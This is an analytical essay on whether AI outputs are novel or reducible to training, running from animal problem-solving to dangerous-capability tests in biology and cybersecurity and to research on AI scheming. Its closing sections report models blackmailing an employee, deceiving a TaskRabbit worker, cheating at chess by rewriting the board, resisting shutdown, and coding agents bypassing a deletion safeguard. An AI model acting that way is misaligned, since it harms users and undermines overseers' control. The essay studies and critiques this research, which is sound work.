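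Suppose all four constants are 1, the letter A appears on 50% of links and Z on 1%, and the rules require Z and forbid B. With natural logarithms, a route using A and then Z has a surprise of (0.69 + 4.61)/2 = 2.65 and a novelty of 4.65. Its utility is 2 × 2 = 4, so it scores 18.6. A longer route using A, A and Z has a lower surprise of 2.00, but its novelty is 5.00 and it scores 20.0. A route using only A scores zero.

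The longer route scores higher although its links are more ordinary on average. The measure treats distance as a sign of originality, which makes some sense if creative ideas connect remote things. But an unnecessary detour would also raise the score, and in mathematics a shorter proof is often the more original one.

Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. At every size, the models' answers became less novel as the researchers added rules. They suggest this trade-off may explain why language models' research ideas often look original but prove impractical, and say it casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of current models.

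This conclusion is too strong. The largest model tested was tiny by current standards, and Varshney, one of the paper's authors, had already proved a similar limit for combinatorial creativity in general. Finding the trade-off in three models doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. Models also now produce mathematical proofs that are both valid and new, even though every step of a proof must obey strict rules, so the trade-off may be real without being severe enough to prevent discoveries.

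A later version of the paper tests large models and people on finding associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things. A blend is a new concept whose structure fits both things. People scored below nearly every model on all three tasks, although the participants weren't chosen for their creative work. The models were 10 to 16 percentage points better at associations and analogies than at blends. When the researchers asked for new concepts, different models often invented the same properties. So an invention can be new to one model even if several others would produce it, and comparing it only with that model's training data would not reveal this.

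### Transfer, new ideas and wide range

Another possible criterion is what a solver can do after it succeeds. Shevlin describes cockatoos that learned to open puzzle boxes with several locks and then, when the layout changed, ignored the locks that no longer mattered. Birds that had only memorised a sequence of movements wouldn't have skipped those locks.

Transfer is good evidence about what the solver learned, but it may not show how the solver found the first solution. Kandula the elephant, for example, used a tyre only after he had used the cube to get food. Failure to transfer doesn't make the first solution old either, because a person can have one good idea and never find another use for it.

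A more demanding criterion requires a new component skill or a new way of representing the problem. This is close to what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field instead of working within them. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, give relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as examples. They model a field as a network of ideas and prove that changes to its axioms have the greatest potential to transform it.

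That result depends on which ideas count as axioms, and people may disagree about this until long after a discovery. The criterion also excludes nearly all human problem solving, including most good mathematics. A weaker version, which requires the solver to produce a component that wasn't available before, is more useful. Some of OpenAI's proofs meet it because they rely on theorems that the model had proved in other manuscripts.

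Some researchers look instead for success across many domains. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli apply this standard to theory of mind, the ability to understand what others see, want or believe. They hold that an animal has it only if it can reason about mental states across very different situations. Applied to problem solving, the same standard would discount a pigeon's solution because the bird can't also use a stick or open a lock. But this measures how general an ability is rather than whether a solution is new, since a specialist can find something new within a narrow field. Buckner (2013) argues in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* that the standard is unfair even for theory of mind.

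### Morgan's Canon and the human standard

Arguments about animal minds often appeal to Morgan's Canon. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, which looked clever to anyone who hadn't seen the dog first do it by accident.

People often defend the Canon as a preference for simple explanations, but which explanation is simplest depends on what is being counted. Suppose people solve a problem by reasoning about causes, and chimpanzees solve it too. Explaining the chimpanzees' success by association alone attributes fewer mental processes to them, but it requires more evolutionary changes than if both species inherited causal reasoning from a shared ancestor. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no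 necessary criterion of its truth".

Curry adds in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that many readers mistakenly take the Canon to rule out mental explanations whenever a behavioural one is possible. Buckner prefers a weaker reading, that we should stay undecided when either kind of process could explain a result. This reading fits the pigeon experiments well. Chaining can explain most of what the birds did, which is a reason to run a test like Cook and Fowler's two-box experiment.

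Under either reading, the Canon is a rule for choosing between explanations of how an animal reached a solution, not for judging whether the solution was new. Even if chaining is the right explanation, the pigeon still pushed a box towards a banana for the first time.

Buckner thinks that researchers who guard against overrating animals often make a different mistake, which he calls *anthropofabulation*. They define an ability by human performance and exaggerate what humans usually do. According to Buckner, Povinelli concedes that people seldom use abstract reasoning about mental states in everyday life. A definition based on that reasoning would therefore exclude much ordinary human social understanding as well as the chimpanzee's.

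Buckner proposes a rule he calls Hume's Dictum, after David Hume, who argued that we should explain an ability shared by people and animals in the same way in both. The rule requires judging both by the same criteria and, as far as possible, giving them comparable learning histories. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that nearly every comparison of theory of mind in apes and humans broke this rule. For example, researchers compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, and tested children, but not apes, with their parents nearby.

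In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) extends the charge to critics of neural networks. Critics often complain that networks need far more data than people do. The Go program AlphaGo trained on about 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning also involves more examples than people usually suppose. The comparison of Go games, for instance, leaves out everything else Lee had learned from.

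Buckner deliberately leaves aside language and the question of whether networks can form new combinations, so his paper doesn't establish that language models meet the human standard. But his argument applies to the criterion we use. If a mathematician used a theorem about electronic circuits to prove something about whole numbers, few people would object that she had merely recombined old results. We should apply the same criterion to a model that does this.

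It is reasonable to search harder for a source when a model produces a solution than when a person does. A frontier model has read far more than any mathematician, so it is more likely to have come across an obscure paper containing the answer. The same rule still applies to both, as long as we treat any source we find the same way.

### A graded checklist

Shevlin's solution to these disputes is to drop the word "creativity" from research on animals. He compares it to "wit, charisma, or good taste", which are useful in conversation but hard to measure. In its place, he recommends narrower terms that researchers can define for themselves. He doesn't offer a test of novelty, but we can apply his advice to it by replacing "Was the solution new?" with five questions that have answers of different strengths:

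1. **What had the solver learned?** The claim to novelty is weakest if the solver had learned the whole solution, stronger if it had learned only the parts, and strongest if it had to produce a missing part itself.
2. **What did the training leave out?** Leaving out only the exact problem is a weak test. Leaving out the combination is a better one, and leaving out all practice at combining similar skills is better still.
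3. **How many skills did the solution join?** The count means something only if we also say how finely we have divided the skills.
4. **How large was the search?** A solution on the first attempt is better evidence of ability than one success in thousands, which luck might explain.
5. **What transferred?** Success may be limited to one layout, or extend to other layouts or to a different kind of problem.

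The fourth question is about the solver more than the solution. Moody similarly distinguishes a creative product from a creative producer. The producer also needs what the philosopher Berys Gaut calls *flair*, which means purpose, understanding, judgement and the ability to evaluate the work. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber partly by chance. The rubber was still new, but his luck affects how much skill we should credit him with.

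The table applies the checklist to the three quick pigeons of 1984, the bumblebees that moved a ball to reach a flower, Yuan and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4.

| Question | Pigeon | Bumblebee | Small trained model | AI proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What had it learned? | Pushing a box to a green spot; climbing on a box and pecking a banana | That the flower held sugar water; moving the ball to reach it | 25 string functions, and how to combine pairs from one set; details of pretraining **unknown** | **Unknown**, though the main ingredients were in the literature |
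| What did training leave out? | Pushing the box towards the banana | Bringing the ball to the flower | Every combination of functions from the other set | A finished proof, since none existed; anything else **unknown** |
| How many skills did it join? | Two | At least two; earlier practice at climbing **unknown** | Up to six, with about 30% correct for three and 15% for four | Several, depending on how finely one divides the proof |
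| How large was the search? | One test, solved in 49 to 101 seconds | One test; with two hidden compartments, 16 of 23 successful bees went straight to the correct side | One answer per problem for the figures above | **Unknown** for this proof; about three hours of computation on average for the selected results |
| What transferred? | **Unknown** | **Unknown** for individual bees, which took one test each | The habit of combining, to number puzzles whose basics it had learned | Researchers reused the key step; whether the model could do so is **unknown** |

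These answers measure different things, so adding them into a single score would be a mistake. The small model joined more skills than the pigeons did, but it had practised combining similar ones. The proof has the strongest claim to be new to the world, but we know less about how a model found it than about how the pigeons reached a toy banana.

A column for a human mathematician would also have many unknown entries. Nobody has a full record of what she has read, and she has thrown away most of her failed attempts. OpenAI could fill in some of the gaps for the AI proof without releasing its training data, by reporting how many attempts the model made and whether a search of the data found anything resembling the key step.

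## Tests of dangerous capability in cybersecurity and biology

A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can complete a harmful task, or help a person complete one. Testers generally use a stand-in, such as a simulated company network. They count how often the model finishes the task alone, or measure uplift, which is how much more successful people are with the model than without it.

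Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do rather than what it will agree to do. The difference can be large. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

A model that recalls a stored method gets the same score on a dangerous capability test as one that works the method out. Novelty matters more in the rules developers use to interpret the scores.

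### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 wording, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

"Novel" here describes the weapon, and the rule doesn't require the model to have an idea with no learned parts. A model that combined published methods in an unusual way could count towards CB-2 if a rare expert would have contributed the same thing. A model could reach CB-1 just by retrieving and explaining what is already known.

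In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. The higher threshold, CB-2, has been harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so a finding in June that a model fell short may not mean quite the same as one in November.

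In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

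These figures suggest that the model helped a lot, but they are people's estimates of what would have happened without it. A comparison with teams doing the same work without the model would be firmer evidence. The quality of the work was also limited, since no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging novelty. It tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work, and it cited papers that were only superficially relevant.

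A model that judges novelty poorly may still be able to produce it. Pryor's porpoises invented new movements without having to assess them, because the trainer did that. A skilled team could likewise discard a model's bad proposals. Poor judgment matters most when the user can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, because the model would then have to supply the expertise the user lacks.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not have triggered CB-2, but he asks what result would have, and doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on the earlier Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Expert exercises are probably closer to the real question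 than an automated quiz, but they are slow, and with 16 people per scenario, a few unusually able participants can change the result.

### Novices in a laboratory

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to ask people what they could have done without the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices and set them laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. They randomly gave about half of them access to AI models and left the rest with only the internet. They registered their plan in advance and ran the trial between June and August 2025.

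Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those without. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found signs that people with models got further through the intermediate steps.

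The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, less than a third of the time.

The models were also more than a year behind the frontier by December 2026, so the result can't be carried over to Mythos 5.2 or its competitors. But some of what held the novices back may improve slowly, because a written explanation doesn't replace practice. A novice has to practise handling cells, much as Epstein's pigeons had to practise pushing a box.

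*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from 2026, fits this explanation. It compared novices with and without AI models on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, some of which took many hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The two studies differed in many ways besides whether participants worked in a laboratory, and neither measured the uplift for people who already have good laboratory skills. Anthropic's exercise with experts comes closer to measuring this but lacks the randomised comparison.

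### A company network with no planted way in

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a model can do the whole task itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on challenges that each require a particular skill and on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. AISI points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps. This distinction is similar to the one between component skills and their combination, except that AISI doesn't know which combinations a model has practised.

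An earlier range, The Last Ones, had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although it solved 73% of expert-level single challenges. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, without retrying, would finish all 32 steps only about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 96% of the time. Real models can retry, so this is only an illustration of how a modest improvement in component skills can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task.

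Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route deliberately left for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether models could discover and exploit a way through a network whose design security experts had reviewed. The models were given one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and no human help.

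AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table combines these results with median times and costs from the technical report, as cited in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
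|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes out of twelve is impressive but doesn't show that the model would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of the same result.

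GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because a model that completes most of the steps in a range still counts as failing. The security firm Irregular tested two of the same models on 226 separate challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is still a big improvement, but the older model was plainly capable of some difficult work.

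The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public could get from them. The network had automated defences but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off one group of protections for technical reasons and that the systems lacked the most recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. It is unclear whether that made the network easier to attack, because a smaller network has fewer ways in but is simpler to explore.

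The most important qualification is that a network configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weak evidence that they can gain one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

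AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, and Zorz reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve performance. AISI tested the models' capability but didn't measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

### Known techniques and original research

AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on existing knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

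So the models started from established knowledge, but familiar techniques were not enough. They had to discover facts about this network that nobody had told them and devise techniques that suited it. A tool that a model builds and then uses during a test is also a component it has produced itself, like some of the theorems behind OpenAI's proofs.

It is less certain how much of the success came from new ideas. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a solution as GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems. But a technique that looked original to AISI may still resemble one in a write-up from the models' training data. Models also did no such research in earlier ranges partly because those ranges contained planted routes, which left little need to invent new ones.

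OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity also mention novelty. The company rates both Astra models "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, and AISI says its own results support the rating. One criterion for the rating, as Thesis9 describes it, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. It seems an attack could meet this criterion even if every technique in it is old, because only the attack as a whole has to be new.

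Attackers outside the laboratory have so far relied on older methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and wrote that none of the weaknesses being exploited were "new or novel". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the agency thinks AI has made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that many of them use cheap open models. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of what the Astra models could do with their safeguards off.

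### Removing knowledge from the training data

None of these tests controls what the model had already learned. Researchers can control this by training a model from scratch without the hazardous material, which is the nearest equivalent to the pigeons that never learned to push.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first used a list of specialist terms to find pretraining documents that might concern biological threats, then used a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise such material, to decide which of those to remove. They trained some models on the filtered text and others on the full collection.

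The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They had removed questions from the test that a model could often get right without knowing any biology, for example by picking the longest option. Correct answers to those questions could have been mistaken for knowledge that survived the filtering.

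O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. The protection was much weaker when the researchers included the relevant information with a question, because the filtered models could then use it.

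The filtering had therefore removed facts but left the ability to read, reason about and apply them. The facts and the ability are distinct, much like the two skills that Cheng and colleagues trained separately. A filtered model with a search engine may then be able to recover much of what the filter removed, if it can find the material.

A 2026 successor, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. It removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability just as much but did less harm to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

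One worry about filtering is that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the related facts that remain. Rathi and Radford's larger models fell further behind in medicine, though one might expect them to have caught up if they had been rebuilding it from the biology and chemistry left in their training text. O'Brien and colleagues' models also didn't rebuild enough to do well on the test questions. But all of these models were small by current standards, and larger ones may be able to piece facts together in ways these could not.

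There is some evidence that it does. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave language models further training on documents listing the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. None of these documents named the city. Afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first. In another experiment, models given only a function's inputs and outputs in training could describe the function. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and when the hidden fact was complicated.

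Working out one city from a list of distances is far easier than reconstructing a body of laboratory knowledge, much of which comes from experiments whose results nobody could deduce. The distances also all pointed to the same answer, whereas a filter leaves only the hints it misses. So the Paris result shows that a model can know a fact even after every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data, but it doesn't show that models can recover what a thorough filter removes.

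Multiple-choice tests aren't well suited to settling this, because they mostly measure whether a model can answer quickly. A better test would be to filter a harmless field such as medicine from the training data of a much larger model, give the model hours to reason without outside sources, and see whether it could solve problems that depend on the missing knowledge. The Astra models took a median of 15 hours or more to get through AISI's network, and a multiple-choice test would have measured very little of that work.

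## What "reducible to training" implies for estimates of danger

In 2024, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that language models pose no existential threat because simple and familiar processes explain everything the models do. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* examines "emergent" abilities, which large models seem to acquire without specific training. It attributes these to memory, command of language and in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. The University of Bath's announcement of the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), says that models therefore "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though people can still misuse them.

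The announcement also said larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. That forecast was wrong, since models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But someone could make the same inference about the models of 2026, so it is worth stating in general form.

1. A model's performance on a test of danger is reducible to training. (Needs evidence.)
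2. Performance that is reducible to training doesn't show that the model can do anything new. (Depends on what "reducible" means.)
3. A model is a serious danger only if it can do something new. (Needs evidence.)
4. So we should lower our estimate of the danger. (An inference from steps 1 to 3.)

Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more cautious. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all" and pointed to other risks, such as fake news.

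Step 3 is the easiest to reject. A known weapon can kill people as surely as a novel one, which is why Anthropic has a separate threshold for known weapons. Step 2 is harder to assess because it treats three different findings as one: that the model had stored the answer, that it recombined skills it already had, and that its behaviour copies examples in the training data.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a similar argument, that language models have no mental states because their training explains their behaviour. They point out that such an argument works only if the explanation by training competes with the explanation it is meant to replace, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better of the two.

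These conditions also apply to claims about capability. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. She may have memorised the answers because the tutor reused questions, which would explain her marks without her being able to do arithmetic. If she instead does well on everyone's tests because she had good teachers, her past still explains her marks, but it gives us no reason to doubt her ability, because it is how she learned arithmetic.

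### If the model had stored the answers

Suppose a model solves 28 of the 40 tasks (70%) in a test of dangerous capability. The testers then discover that 10 of the tasks, all of which the model solved, had leaked into its training data. It solved 18 of the other 30, so the best estimate of its success rate on new tasks falls from 70% to 60%.

This is a modest correction, considering that a quarter of the test had leaked. If the leaked tasks were typical, the model would probably have solved about six of them anyway, so the leak added about four successes. If they were easier than the rest, and the model would have solved eight without help, a fair score would be 26 out of 40, or 65%. Thirty tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. A model that solves 18 of 30 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 42% to 75%, a range that includes the original 70%.

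The correction also depends on which tasks count as fresh. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a minor variation on a known question, such as changing the names, may also be a form of contamination, and that no settled rule exists for how different a question must be. If six of the 30 fresh tasks were reworded versions of something in the training data, and the model had solved all six, its score on the remaining tasks would be 12 out of 24, or 50%.

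This finding supports a lower estimate of what the model can do on new tasks, but it doesn't make the stored answer any less dangerous. Some stored answers are useless outside the test, such as the password to a simulated network. But if the model has stored a working method for doing harm, a user who extracts it can use it just as well as one the model worked out. The danger then depends on uplift, meaning how much the method adds to what the user could already do. Uplift is small if anyone could find the method in a minute, but could be large if the method is scattered across obscure papers.

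### If the model recombined skills it already had

Now suppose the testers find that the model solved the 18 fresh tasks by joining skills it had learned separately. Its success rate on such tasks is still 60%, because the testers got that figure by counting successes, and learning how the model succeeded doesn't change the count. Here training explains the model's capability without reducing it, just as good teachers explain the student's ability.

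Grzankowski and colleagues make much the same point about the common remark that a model only predicts the next word. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, so training a model on prediction is no reason to think it hasn't learned some logic.

"Only recombination" can also cover a very large range of behaviour. If a model has 50 skills and can use any of them at each of three steps, with repeats allowed, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible sequences. Without one of those skills, there are still 49 × 49 × 49 = 117,649, about 6% fewer. A missing skill matters more in longer tasks, ruling out about 18% of ten-step sequences and 48% of those with 32 steps, the length of one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

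These counts alone are a poor measure of danger. Most of the sequences would be useless, and the useful ones rely on some skills more than others. If every harmful sequence needs the missing skill, the model can't complete any of them, even though 94% of all three-step sequences remain. If two skills can do the same job, losing one may make no difference. A model may also have every skill but fail to combine them, as two of Qu's three models did even after reinforcement learning. The 125,000 is therefore an upper limit on what those skills could produce in three steps.

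The recombination account can raise or lower a forecast of danger. It predicts that a model will fail at any task that needs a skill it lacks. This is more useful than saying that a model predicts text, which Grzankowski and colleagues criticise as an explanation because people apply it after the fact and can't use it to work out what a model will do next. But the predicted failure may not occur if a user supplies the missing skill in the prompt or does that step themselves, much as the biology models trained on filtered text could use facts given to them with a question.

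Recombination can also raise estimates of what modest further training would unlock. Suppose two models both score zero on a harmful task, but one has every component skill and the other lacks two. The first may need only some practice at combining its skills, since a hundred examples were enough for Qu's models to start combining two skills they already had. A tester who dismissed the first model's abilities as old skills would miss the best available warning about what it might do next.

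Qu proposes looking for such cases by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. Suppose the model never finishes a four-step task alone, but finishes 10% of the time when given the first step and 70% of the time when given the first two. It can evidently carry out the later steps, so the difficulty is in the early ones. The 70% is also a rough estimate of how often it could succeed for a user who already knows the first two steps. For a dangerous task, testers would have to use a safe substitute.

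### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the tests discussed so far, the model was trying to do what somebody asked. Other tests put a model in a situation where it might do harm without being asked, so its propensities matter as well as its capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model might know how to prevent its own shutdown but never try, or it might try without knowing how.

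Suppose a model tries to sabotage its users' work in one run out of every 1,000, and succeeds 60% of the times it tries. A million runs would then produce about 600 successful sabotages. Halving either the rate of attempts or the rate of success would halve the harm. If a criminal asks for the sabotage, the rate of attempts depends on how often the model agrees to such requests, instead of being one in 1,000.

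The two also behave differently when researchers measure them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for test results and adapt it to tendencies:

- Capability: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- Tendency: P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

P is the probability of success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. In the capability formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b. In the tendency formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, and the model does well only if θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The constant A makes the peak equal to 1.

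More ability never lowers a model's chance of success, but too much or too little of a tendency can. For example, if a model has to choose the pot with more money, and a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red will lead it to choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, a slight preference does no harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that measuring capabilities and tendencies together predicted a model's results better than measuring either alone. They tested mild tendencies, such as caution about risk, and used prompts to push models towards them. The results support the distinction between capabilities and tendencies, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would sabotage anything of its own accord.

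### Scheming and the apes that learned to sign

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers or users didn't intend. Several well-known experiments appear to show it. In one, a model working as a company's assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him. A deflationary explanation is that the model was following its instructions, or continuing the kind of story in which an AI does this.

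In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many researchers came to believe that apes could form sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, but after recording and counting Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting them without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace concluded that an ape might keep signing until the treat arrived.

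Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, see four of the same weaknesses in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test that keeps out bots. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That may show only that models follow instructions.
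- **Unclear theory.** Some experiments tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. A model that wavered between two contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend would alarm nobody.
- **Exaggerated language.** One paper uses forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretence means for a system that can take on any role. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't behave like one at home.

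They don't claim scheming is impossible, and they say they want better evidence because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They also accept some findings. For example, they agree that the model o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

The comparison with apes fails on the question of ability. Terrace's finding undermined the evidence that Nim *could* form sentences, whereas a finding that the blackmail scenario steered the model towards blackmail undermines the evidence that it *tends* to blackmail people. The model still read the emails, spotted the opportunity and wrote the threat, so someone who wanted a model to do this could steer it deliberately. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a capable model that always complies is a lesser risk because we can tell it what to do, but this is reassuring only if the person giving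 the instructions means well.

They also concede that models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months. The collapse of the ape-language projects also left some questions about apes open. Smithsonian Magazine describes the later success of Kanzi, a bonobo who understood a good deal of spoken English and communicated with people through printed symbols.

Whether an anecdote is good evidence depends on the claim. If a developer says its model never blackmails anyone, a single case disproves the claim, even without a control group. Claims about how often the model blackmails people, or why, need the counting and comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

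The actor analogy is also less reassuring than it first seems. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users always deal with a character, so the character's tendencies are what matter to them. A model with access to an email account can also send threats to real people, whereas an actor's threats are only part of a performance.

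### Better evidence about tendencies

Later studies answer some of these criticisms. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most models resisted shutdown less often, but still resisted sometimes, when researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. So contradictory instructions explain part of the resistance but probably not all of it.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested 23 models while changing 12 features of their situations, six strategic and six not. The two kinds of feature explained about equal amounts of the models' behaviour, whereas the strategic ones should have explained most of it if models misbehaved mainly because they were calculating how to get their way. Strategic features didn't become more important in more capable models, though there was some evidence that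 these models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. The result is mixed for both sides, since strategy mattered but so did features that a pure schemer would have no reason to care about.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) addresses the complaint that experiments are artificial by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. It found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents bypassed a safeguard against deleting files, and users lost important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

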